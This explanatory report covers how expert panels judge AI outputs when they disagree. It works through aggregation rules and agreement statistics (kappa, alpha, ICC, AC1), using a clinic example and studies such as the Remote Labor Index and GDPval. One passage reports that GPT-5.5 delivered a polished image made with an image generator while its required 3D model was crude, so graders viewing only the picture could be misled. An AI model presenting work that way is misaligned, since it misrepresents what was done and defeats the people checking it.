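# Acceptance testing of AI outputs by experts who disagree

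## What an expert-judged acceptance test is

An acceptance test is a procedure for deciding whether to accept or reject something. AI outputs such as legal memos, replies to patients and building plans often have no answer key, so qualified experts judge whether they are good enough. These experts often disagree. Two doctors can carefully read the same AI-written reply and reach opposite verdicts. The difficulty is writing the requirements, collecting the verdicts and combining them so that the final decision is still meaningful.

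The term "acceptance test" comes from software contracts and factory inspection. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a standard vocabulary, defines acceptance testing as testing to determine whether a system satisfies its acceptance criteria and "to enable the customer ...". In manufacturing, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, the statisticians Dodge and Romig popularised accepting or rejecting a whole batch based on a random sample, and the US military first applied this practice to bullets in the Second World War.

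### The parts of a test

A running example, invented for this report, is a clinic that wants an AI system to answer patients' written questions. One patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The system answers that an occasional dose is unlikely to harm most people, but that regular use can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of lisinopril. It adds that paracetamol is usually the better choice and that she should talk to a pharmacist if the headache lasts more than three days.

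That answer is the output, the thing being tested. The criteria are the stated requirements that an output meets or does not meet, and the clinic has written three. Accuracy means every factual statement is correct. Completeness means the answer contains what the patient needs in order to choose. Safety means a patient who follows the answer runs no avoidable risk. The graders are the people who judge the output, here a family doctor, a pharmacist and an emergency physician. Each judgement a grader makes is a verdict.

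An aggregation rule turns several verdicts into one. Majority vote is a familiar rule, and unanimity is a stricter one. The clinic has to combine verdicts from three people on three criteria, and a rule for combining the people's verdicts doesn't determine how to combine the criteria.

The last part is the decision threshold, which sets how much acceptance is enough. When three graders judge a single answer by majority vote, the threshold is two graders, which is hard to distinguish from the aggregation rule. The difference is clearer when the clinic judges the whole system. It might use majority vote to judge each of 200 sample answers, then put the system into use only if at least 190 are accepted. The choice of threshold depends on whether it is worse to accept an output that should fail (a false acceptance) or reject one that should pass (a false rejection). SEBoK's *Acceptance Sampling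 (glossary)* (2025), a systems engineering reference, calls the corresponding errors for a batch of goods consumer risk and producer risk.

In the software vocabulary, "a user, customer, or other authorized entity" decides whether to accept. In the clinic that would be someone like the medical director, who need not be one of the graders. A customer who checks a delivery in person judges it and decides whether to accept it at the same time. When a panel of experts does the judging, someone else is responsible for the decision. That person needs to know beforehand what to do if two experts give a pass and one gives a fail.

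### Benchmarks and automatic checks

An acceptance test has to end in a decision, while a benchmark only has to measure how good models are or rank them. NIST makes the same distinction for factory lots, where the main purpose of sampling is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

A benchmark becomes an acceptance test only when somebody commits to a threshold and to what follows from reaching it. Pass-or-fail verdicts alone are not enough. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which covers professional spreadsheet work, ranks models by the average share of attempts that meet every criterion of a task, but the ranking doesn't set the share at which an accountant could start to rely on a model. The top-ranked model may also still fail most tasks. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best AI agent at the time did acceptable work on 2.5% of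 the freelance projects tested.

A program can check some outputs, but it may pass work that an expert would reject. In software, for example, developers write automated tests that new code either passes or fails. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, compared such tests with expert acceptance. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written code changes for real software issues. Most of these changes had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected code did not fix the problem or broke something else, and some worked but fell short of the project's standards of style and quality.

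To allow for noise, METR mixed in 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know where any change came from, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 34/68, or 50%.

Part of the shortfall may come from the set-up, since the issues were old and the reviewers lacked their usual automatic tools. The maintainers also rated the merged human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, which suggests to METR that personal judgement matters mostly in deciding whether a nearly acceptable change is good enough. The AI agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap for current models may well differ. Newer models do not change the 68%, because it reflects the experts and their working conditions.

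The maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one issue. For this kind of work, passing the automated tests is therefore nearly necessary for acceptance but far from sufficient. A sensible acceptance test runs the automated tests first and has experts review only the changes that pass.

### Three forms of judgement

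Experts can deliver their verdicts in different forms, and the form affects what a disagreement between them can reveal.

In a holistic judgement, the grader gives a single verdict on the whole output against a stated standard. Suppose an architect reviews an AI-drawn kitchen plan under the instruction "accept this if you would send it to a client under your own name". She rejects it within two minutes because the fridge door would hit the wall, a fault she can act on without a written criterion about fridge doors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this form, with acceptance by a reasonable client as the standard, because they found that work could satisfy a detailed rubric and still fall below professional standards. If a second architect accepts the plan, however, the two verdicts alone do not show what the architects disagree about, so it would help for the test's designers to require written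 reasons.

In a blind comparison, a grader sees an AI system's work and a human's without labels, and picks the better one or calls a tie. If a property lawyer reads two unlabelled summaries of the same lease and prefers the paralegal's to the AI's, the AI has lost. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts compare professional work in this way, though they warn that graders may have been able to recognize some models by their style. The method is attractive because the human's work serves as the standard, so nobody has to write one down. But the verdict then depends on the quality of that work, so a tie with a careless summary is a poor reason to accept the AI's, and a narrow loss to an excellent one is a poor reason to reject it. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes they saw, which suggests that work can be as good as a professional's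 and still be unacceptable to a professional.

With a rubric, the grader checks each criterion separately. Suppose a tax adviser checks an AI-written memo against three criteria: it gives the correct filing deadline, it states the penalty for missing that deadline, and it warns that the client's second home changes the answer. If the memo meets the first two but lacks the warning, the adviser records yes, yes, no.

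*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, defines a criterion as a "self-contained acceptance statement" for a pass-or-fail judgement, and its annotators label each one as a must-have or a nice-to-have. It calls each criterion a "rubric", a word most other work uses for the whole set. *Xpertbench* (2026) limits each criterion to one well-defined requirement. Its experts weight each criterion from 1 to 10 by importance, and at least one other expert in the field reviews the set. Sets in *GDP.xlsx* have 3 to 30 criteria, with an average of about 11. *PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, has more than 19,000 criteria for some 1,100 tasks, or about 17 per task.

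Some of these criteria are close to something a program could check. When a *GDP.xlsx* criterion concerns a number, it gives the expected value and sometimes a tolerance. Other criteria leave as much to the grader as a holistic judgement does, so *LifeSearch* marks each criterion as objective or subjective. Graders who use a rubric can therefore still disagree, but the rubric shows which criteria they disagree on. It also takes more work beforehand and may leave out something that matters.

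The decision to accept an output also depends on how the yes-or-no verdicts are combined. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, reports the same item verdicts as a plain share of items passed, as a weighted score, and as a strict pass that requires every item. Under the scheme in *KWBench* (2026), which tests knowledge work, an output that fails a single mandatory criterion scores zero. The tax memo scores two thirds on the plain count, but would score zero under the *KWBench* scheme if the warning about the second home were mandatory.

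### When the experts split

The clinic uses a small rubric, and its three graders return these verdicts on the ibuprofen answer:

| Grader | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | pass | pass | pass |
| Pharmacist | pass | fail | pass |
| Emergency physician | pass | pass | fail |

The pharmacist objects that the answer doesn't mention that ibuprofen and lisinopril together can harm the kidneys, especially in a patient who also takes a diuretic. She still gives it a pass for safety because it steers the patient towards paracetamol. The emergency physician thinks the answer covers what the patient wanted to know, but warns that a sudden, severe headache in someone with high blood pressure can be an emergency. The answer's only advice about a persisting headache is to talk to a pharmacist after three days. The family doctor passes everything and leaves no comment.

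One explanation is that a grader is unreliable. The family doctor may have been tired when he read the answer and might fail it tomorrow. The clinic could check by giving him the same answer again some weeks later, mixed in with others.

The criteria may also be unclear. The pharmacist and the emergency physician both object to the samekind of fault, an omission, but one treats it as a completeness problem and the other as a safety problem, and the clinic's wording allows either. If the clinic added the criterion "the answer names the symptoms that call for urgent care", all three experts would probably agree on whether the answer meets it.

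Graders may also disagree because they hold different standards for what an answer should contain, even when they agree on what it does contain. An emergency physician, who sees the rare patient whose headache is caused by a brain bleed, may want a routine reply to list alarming symptoms. A family doctor, who sees hundreds of patients with ordinary headaches, may think such a list does more harm than good. Rereading the answer would not resolve this disagreement, and more precise wording in the rubric would only lead them to argue about whether the new criterion belongs there.

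The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Adding graders helps average out the errors of a tired reader, but it does little when every grader has to interpret the same ambiguous sentence. A split often has more than one cause, and a single table of verdicts is not enough to separate them.

Meanwhile the medical director has to decide whether to send the answer. Suppose the clinic requires an answer to pass all three criteria and settles disagreements by majority. If the director counts votes criterion by criterion, accuracy passes by three to none, and completeness and safety each pass by two to one, so the answer goes out. If each grader first decides whether the answer passes all three criteria, only the family doctor accepts it, and the answer fails by two to one. Majority vote can therefore produce either result from the same nine verdicts, unless the clinic has settled the order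 of counting in advance.

### What the verdict is for

People collect expert verdicts to release one output, to approve a system based on a sample of its outputs, or to label training data. These purposes are easy to confuse, but a disagreement among experts that is tolerable for one can be serious for another.

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals involves both release and approval. The state lets a company, Doctronic, use an AI system to renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. Under the plan in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a licensed physician at first reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the system proves consistently safe, physicians move to reviewing renewals soon after they go out, and later to checking a random sample. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the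 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to report each month how often physicians agree with the system, with separate rates for acceptances and denials. So in the first phase, a physician's verdict decides whether one prescription is released and also counts as evidence for or against the system.

The evidence is weaker than the number of reviews suggests. The department promises further analysis of cases where the physician and the AI system disagree, but a renewal that both wrongly approve is recorded as agreement. That is a single false acceptance, but if the reviewing physicians share a lenient habit, the agreement rate will look good largely because of their leniency rather than the system's performance.

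Utah's own experts also disagreed, and their dispute mixed the two purposes. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the department to suspend the trial. The department understood them to be worried that the AI system would come to authorise refills without enough clinical oversight, which is an objection to approving the system. The department declined, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is an argument that each output was safe to release, and it can be right even if the members' objection is also right.

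Training is a looser use of expert verdicts, because a training label doesn't decide whether an output reaches anyone. Patwardhan and colleagues, for instance, trained an experimental model to compare pieces of work the way their experts did. A developer collecting training labels can record that two out of three graders passed an answer, instead of reducing the split to a yes or a no. Random errors in single verdicts tend to average out over thousands of examples, but the model learns any preference that most of the graders share. If the clinic's graders mostly dislike long lists of warnings, a system trained on their verdicts will learn to leave the warnings out, even for the patient with the sudden headache.

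## How agreement among graders is measured

If the clinic's graders judge a hundred answers instead of one, the clinic can measure how often they disagree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of verdicts that match. But graders who accept nearly everything, or nearly nothing, will match most of the time by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation deal with this in different ways, and the choice of measure can completely change how strong the agreement appears. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval, two prominent evaluations of AI at professional work, report agreement figures that look different after a correction for chance.

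### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the family doctor and the pharmacist each accept or reject the same 100 answers.

| | Pharmacist accepts | Pharmacist rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | 75 | 10 |
| Doctor rejects | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 85 answers (75 + 10), so percent agreement is 85%. With three graders, each answer yields three pairs of verdicts, and percent agreement is the share of all pairs that match. An answer that splits the panel two to one has one matching pair out of three. Some researchers report the share of answers on which all graders agree, which is usually lower. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), where three people sorted Danish benchmark questions into two categories, 89% of pairs matched and all three people agreed on 84% of the questions.

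Percent agreement is easy to understand, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that it can overestimate reliability, especially when one category is much more common than the other. The doctor accepts 85% of the answers and the pharmacist 80%. If each gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the answers and both reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, so they would agree on 71% by chance.

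In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed measuring how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders use:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the doctor and the pharmacist, kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when graders agree less often than chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with more lopsided verdicts, in which two graders agree on 90% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

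The correction calculates how often the graders would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but accepted outputs at random. Nobody grades like that, so this chance agreement is only a baseline. The baseline also depends on the outputs. If the clinic buys a better system and both graders start accepting more answers, chance agreement rises, and kappa can fall even though the graders are as careful as before.

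Cohen's formula covers two graders. Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger panels in 1971 by pooling everyone's verdicts into one acceptance rate. If that rate is *a*, two random verdicts match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which simplifies to 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*). This formula is enough to check many published agreement figures.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its basic form treats any two different verdicts as equally far apart. That is fine for accept and reject, but on a five-point scale a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, built a measure around the size of disagreements:

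alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two verdicts on the same output. Chance disagreement is the average distance between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure distance. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it is 0 when the two match and 1 when they differ. For scores with equal steps, it is the squared difference between the scores. For ranked categories, it depends on how many verdicts fall between the two ranks.

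In the clinic's table, 15% of the pairs differ. The pool holds 165 acceptances and 35 rejections, and two verdicts drawn from it at random differ 29% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.29, or 0.48. Alpha and kappa are nearly always close for two graders with similar acceptance rates, but alpha also handles graded scores, panels of any size and missing verdicts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used the ranked version of alpha because 16 volunteers shared the scoring and the pairs of graders varied from item to item. Alpha was 0.75 on one set of items and 0.83 on another. Like ranked alpha, a weighted form of Cohen's kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

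Partial credit can mislead in an acceptance test. If the pass mark is 3, graders who give a 2 and a 3 are one point apart but reach opposite decisions, while graders who give a 3 and a 5 are two points apart but both accept. Graders can therefore have a high alpha on their scores and still split often on whether to accept. The clinic should also calculate agreement on the decisions.

### The intraclass correlation

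For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs. Suppose the clinic's three graders score four answers from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Family doctor | Pharmacist | Emergency physician | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

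The calculation starts with the spread among graders. The squared distances of the twelve scores from their answer's mean add up to 14. Dividing by 8 (four answers times one less than the number of graders) gives a within-answer variance, *W*, of 1.75. Next comes the spread among answers. The four means lie 2, 0, 2 and 0 points from the overall mean of 6, and the squares add up to 8. Multiplying by the three graders and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of answers) gives a between-answer figure, *B*, of 8. With *k* graders, the two versions of the ICC are:

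ICC for one grader = (*B* − *W*) / (*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*) = 6.25 / 11.5 = 0.54

ICC for the average of *k* graders = (*B* − *W*) / *B* = 6.25 / 8 = 0.78

The average of several graders' scores is more reliable than one grader's score because their individual errors partly cancel. If *r* is the ICC for one grader, the ICC for the average of *k* graders is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. The ICC counts a mistake that all the graders share as a real difference between answers.

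*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for the same human graders, who used a scale from 0 to 4. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, while the ICC for the panel's average was 0.802, about what the formula gives for three graders. The higher figure applies only when the decision is based on the panel's average, as it was there. If one pharmacist reads each answer and sends it out, the single-grader figure applies.

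This version of the ICC counts a grader's consistent strictness as error. Another version ignores it, so an emergency physician who always scores two points below the family doctor could have perfect "consistency" with him. But with a pass mark of 6, she would reject every answer he scores 6 or 7, so an acceptance test needs the version that counts strictness. The ICC also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. If all the answers are about equally good, *B* is small and the ICC will be low even for careful graders.

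### Customary cut-offs

Researchers usually label these coefficients in words. The most familiar labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), who called a kappa up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. Krippendorff is stricter. He asks for an alpha of at least 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions down to about 0.67. For the ICC, Koo and Li (2016) call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and higher values excellent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, treats a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

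Landis and Koch would call a coefficient of 0.65 "substantial" agreement, while Krippendorff would consider it too low for even tentative conclusions. None of these cut-offs comes from calculating how many bad decisions a given level of agreement would cause, and Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions arbitrary. The labels are therefore useful mainly as a common vocabulary. A clinic that sends out medical advice and a shop that sends out product descriptions have no reason to use the same cut-off.

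### The Remote Labor Index

Graders for the Remote Labor Index apply its reasonable-client standard to 240 projects, such as product animations and floor plans. They see the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's original work and the AI's version. They judge whether the AI's work falls short, is as good as the freelancer's, or is better, and the last two count as acceptance. Graders are supposed to forgive small flaws in the AI's work if the freelancer's has similar ones. They have about 20 minutes and take 11.4 on average, partly because they can stop as soon as they find a critical fault.

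Mazeika and colleagues describe a majority vote among three independent graders, though in an appendix they put the number at two or three. They report 94.4% agreement and call this high reliability. But agreement this high is expected when graders reject nearly every project, and even the best AI agent had only 2.5% of its projects accepted.

How impressive 94.4% agreement is depends on how often an individual grader accepts. The table uses the formula 1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is that acceptance rate. This assumes that 94.4% is the share of pairs of accept-or-reject decisions that match.

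| Share each grader accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa at 94.4% observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 4.5% | 91.4% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |
| 15.8% | 73.4% | 0.79 |

With 94.4% agreement and a 3% acceptance rate, the graders would be doing barely better than chance. With a 4.5% acceptance rate, the same agreement would be "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Mazeika and colleagues did not publish the individual acceptance rates, so readers cannot tell from the 94.4% how reliable the acceptances are.

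The published results allow a rough estimate of kappa. If three graders judged every project, each two-to-one split leaves two of the three pairs in disagreement, so disagreement among 5.6% of pairs means that the graders split on 8.4% of projects. The majority accepted an average of only 1.75% of projects across the six agents in the main results. Most splits must therefore have been one vote to accept against two to reject, and over 60% of individual votes to accept would have been outvoted. Kappa would be between about 0.14 and 0.36. This estimate could be too low, because the published acceptance rates come after an audit that may have overturned some majority acceptances.

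This casts doubt on the verdicts for the small group of outputs that came close to passing. It doesn't undermine the main result that the agents failed almost everything. When three people reject a corrupt video file, their judgment is credible without kappa.

The Remote Labor Index also has graders compare two AI agents' work on the same project and say which is closer to acceptable, or that they are equally close. Graders agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the three options. That gives a kappa of about 0.35, or somewhat less if they used the options unevenly. Only 5.9% of cases had one vote for each agent. If that figure is also a share of grader pairs, most disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and giving those half credit raises the chance-corrected figure to about 0.45. The comparisons may therefore be at least as reliable as the acceptance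 verdicts, even though agreement on the verdicts was 94.4%.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as AI work became more complex, and suggested more experienced graders and longer evaluations in response. The work has improved, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the top acceptance rate had reached 16.1%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, still gives the agreement figure from the launch, 94.4%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the developers do not state how many graders judge the later agents.

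Percent agreement would probably fall even if the graders stayed equally good, because there are now more acceptances to disagree about. If each grader accepts 15.8% of the work, chance agreement is 73.4%. If observed agreement then dropped to 85%, kappa would be 0.44, which is higher than the launch estimate. Lower percent agreement in a future update would therefore be weak evidence that the grading had worsened.

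### GDPval

GDPval's blind comparisons, by contrast, cover work where AI systems often win, so the agreement figure looks much less impressive. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, three graders judged each of the three outputs that each model produced for each of 220 tasks, a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

A grader's verdict becomes a score of 1 if the AI's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work wins. Agreement between two graders is one minus the gap between their scores, averaged over all pairs:

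agreement = average of (1 − |first score − second score|)

Two graders score 1 for agreement if both prefer the human's work, 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they have opposite preferences. Human experts scored 70.8% on this measure, and an experimental AI grader came within about five points of that.

The half credit for ties raises chance agreement too. Suppose the AI wins 36% of verdicts, ties 12% and loses 52%, which is close to the best model's results in the original study. Two random verdicts are a win and a loss with probability 2 × 0.36 × 0.52 = 37.4%. They are a tie and something else with probability 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21.1%, which counts half. The average gap is therefore 0.374 + 0.106 = 0.48, and chance agreement is 52%. Agreement corrected for chance is (0.708 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.39.

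Given these shares, the experts achieved about two fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance. That is modest for people who spent over an hour on each comparison, though it's no worse than the estimate for the Remote Labor Index, whose percent agreement is more than 20 points higher. Patwardhan and colleagues also had other experts review a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of the new ratings, the expert judged GPT-5's work to be better.

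Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha "less directly applicable" because their scores are ordinal, meaning ordered. This is a fair objection to the basic forms of Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, which count a win and a tie from two graders as just as much of a disagreement as a win and a loss. The objection is weak for alpha, which has versions for ordinal and interval scales, as The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* notes in explaining its choice of measure. Correcting for chance would not have required a new statistic either, since the GDPval formula already defines a distance between scores. Dividing the observed average distance by the chance distance, as alpha does, gives the 0.39 above. Krippendorff's standard versions measure distance a little differently, so the official alpha would not be exactly the same.

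The correction matters most when comparing models. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models. They say this is because experts can more easily tell these models' work from a human's and are less likely to prefer it. Part of the effect is due to chance agreement. Excluding ties, chance agreement is 78% for GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, and 52% for GPT-5, which won 39%. Without the correction, it is unclear whether the experts judged GPT-4o's work more consistently than GPT-5's.

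Models now do better than they did in the original study. In a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best model won or tied roughly 74% of the time, which Brand and Burnham break down as 60% wins and 14% ties. Chance agreement would now be about 57%, so if experts still agreed 70.8% of the time, agreement corrected for chance would fall from 0.39 to about 0.32.

### When nearly everything passes

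Chance correction can also give graders a lower score than they seem to deserve. Suppose the clinic's system improves until the doctor and the pharmacist each accept 95 of 100 answers, and they reject none of the same answers. They agree on 90 answers. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05.

If one grader accepts every output and the other rejects at least one, kappa is exactly zero, because the observed agreement and the chance agreement both equal the second grader's acceptance rate. This happened in some of the data in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two people checked an AI system's output and found most of it correct. If both graders accept everything, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

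Small samples add to the problem. In the Danish data of *Gold vs. Translation*, 277 of 300 individual labels fell into one category, so the estimate of kappa depended largely on the other 23. The estimate was 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids these collapses. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that graders guess on only some outputs and that two guesses match half the time. He treats an even mix of acceptances and rejections as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided mix as a sign of little. If the average acceptance rate is *a*, chance agreement is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which shrinks towards zero as the verdicts become lopsided, whereas kappa's estimate grows towards one. For the doctor and the pharmacist, chance agreement is 9.5%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1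 − 0.095), or 0.89.

Several recent papers report both coefficients. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged whether individual peer-review comments, some from human reviewers and some from AI systems, were correct. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, people answered yes to a yes-or-no question about completeness only 11.8% of the time.

| Verdicts | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
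|---|---|---|---|
| *Gold vs. Translation*, Danish labels | 89% | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, human comments | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, AI comments | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, completeness | about 88% (calculated from kappa) | 0.41 | 0.85 |

Kappa varies a great deal across these rows, while AC1 stays close to percent agreement. Whether that stability is an advantage depends on Gwet's assumption about guessing, which cannot be confirmed from the verdicts. Two graders who accept 95% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree on 90.5% and have an AC1 of 0.90, which Landis and Koch would label almost perfect. At a 3% acceptance rate, the Remote Labor Index's graders would have an AC1 of 0.94, and so would people who accepted 3% of projects at random.

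The low kappas also reflect how rarely graders agree on the less common verdict. In the example with 95 acceptances each, the doctor and the pharmacist each rejected five answers, but never the same one. A clinic that relies on them to catch dangerous answers should worry about that, and kappa reflects it while AC1 does not. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, if both scientists marked about the same share of comments as incorrect, the kappa of 0.12 for human comments implies that the second scientist agreed with only about one in five "incorrect" verdicts. For AI comments, it was about half. The AC1 values of 0.81 and 0.84 barely reflect this difference.

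The simplest remedy is to report agreement on acceptances and agreement on rejections separately. In the clinic's first table, the two graders issued 35 rejections, of which 20 matched, so agreement on rejections is 57%. They issued 165 acceptances, of which 150 matched, so agreement on acceptances is 91%. Publishing the full table of counts is better, because readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

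### Why agreement is not correctness

All of these measures compare graders with each other. Two pharmacists who each judge 90% of answers correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 82% of them (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). Two others who rely on the same outdated interaction guide might both misjudge the same 20% of answers, so they would agree on every answer while judging only 80% correctly.

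Training graders can widen this gap between agreement and correctness. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions and audited their graders until agreement reached at least 85% on a sample of projects, and the final version produced the 94.4%. This is sensible, since graders who read the question differently can't produce a meaningful majority. But the resulting agreement shows only that the graders learned to apply the instructions in the same way. No client took part in the grading, so we don't know whether real clients would make the same decisions.

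Besides measuring agreement, Mazeika and colleagues audited every case in which a grader had accepted an AI's work, and two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects for wrongful rejections. They found none, which puts the rate of wrongful rejections below 5.8% with 95% confidence. But if 5.8% of the rejected projects had deserved to pass, the best agent's acceptance rate would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. The check also relied on the researchers' own judgement, so they would not have noticed any standard that they shared with their graders.

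Some faults are easy for a whole panel to miss. For an architecture project in the Center for AI Safety's update, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have come from its 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. Graders who opened only the picture could easily have agreed that the work was good.

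## How reliable expert grading of AI responses has proved

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval, which cover large pieces of work from many professions, found modest chance-corrected agreement among graders. Studies of narrower tasks have found anything from almost complete agreement, among mathematicians judging which AI proofs are correct, to almost none, among members of the public judging whether a chatbot sides with its user. Much of the difference seems to come from the question the graders had to answer.

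### Medicine

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge short AI answers to questions from a German flashcard collection for medical students. Each question was a text with one gap to fill. Five AI models answered 200 questions each, and all ten physicians judged the same 1,000 answers. They marked each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They could see the flashcard's own answer, but they worked alone and never discussed the grading standard.

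On average, two physicians agreed on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61. Percent agreement ranged from 80% to 89% depending on the model. It was highest for Gemma 3 4B, a weak model whose answers the panel judged correct only 13.6% of the time. The larger Gemma 3 27B had lower percent agreement (83%) but a higher kappa (0.66, compared with 0.62 for the 4B model).

A clinic that has one doctor check each answer needs to know how often that doctor would disagree with a panel. Philipp and colleagues compared each of ten physicians with the majority of the other nine and found that they agreed 88.3% of the time, which is good for people who never trained together. But the physicians were grading short answers with the correct answer on screen. A doctor checking a reply to a patient's question about ibuprofen would have no correct answer to compare it with.

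These figures also exclude answers that physicians declined to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. A quarter of the physicians abstained on more than 41% of answers to the hardest questions. Agreement would probably have been lower if physicians had had to judge every answer.

The same physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were. When they rated each one easy, medium or hard, alpha was only 0.21, compared with about 0.60 for correctness. The flashcard shows the right answer but not what counts as hard, and a neurologist and a paediatrician may well struggle with different questions.

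For another 3,600 questions in the benchmark, two physicians graded each answer. Of the 18,000 answers, 2,770 had no majority, and a verdict from the tenth physician resolved 91.6% of these. That figure mainly shows that the tenth physician was willing to give a verdict, because a third vote on a split yes-or-no question always produces a majority unless the third grader abstains. In effect, about 14% of the labels in this part of the benchmark are one physician's opinion.

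### Emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two graders from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies on three qualities: Soothe (comforting the user), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the user's view of what caused the problem or who is in the wrong). An average of three lay graders then scored each reply with a simplified version of the same rubric.

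| Quality | Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa, 95% interval) | Agreement among lay graders (ICC for one grader) | Share of expert-confirmed cases that a lay majority noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 (0.58 to 0.90) | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframe | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.85) | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | 0.40 (0.04 to 0.64) | 0.08 | 60% |

The experts and the replies were the same in all three rows, so the differences in the experts' column come from what they had to look for. A lack of variety in the replies does not explain the low kappa for Endorse either, because Chi and colleagues used an AI grader's ratings to pick replies across the range of Endorse scores. With two graders and 60 replies, the intervals are wide, and the true kappa for Endorse could be close to zero or fairly good.

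Graders can usually tell from the wording whether a reply offers comfort, but it can be harder to tell whether it endorses the user's view. If a user complains about her sister and the reply is "you deserved better than that", one grader may read it as sympathy for her feelings and another as a judgment that the sister was wrong.

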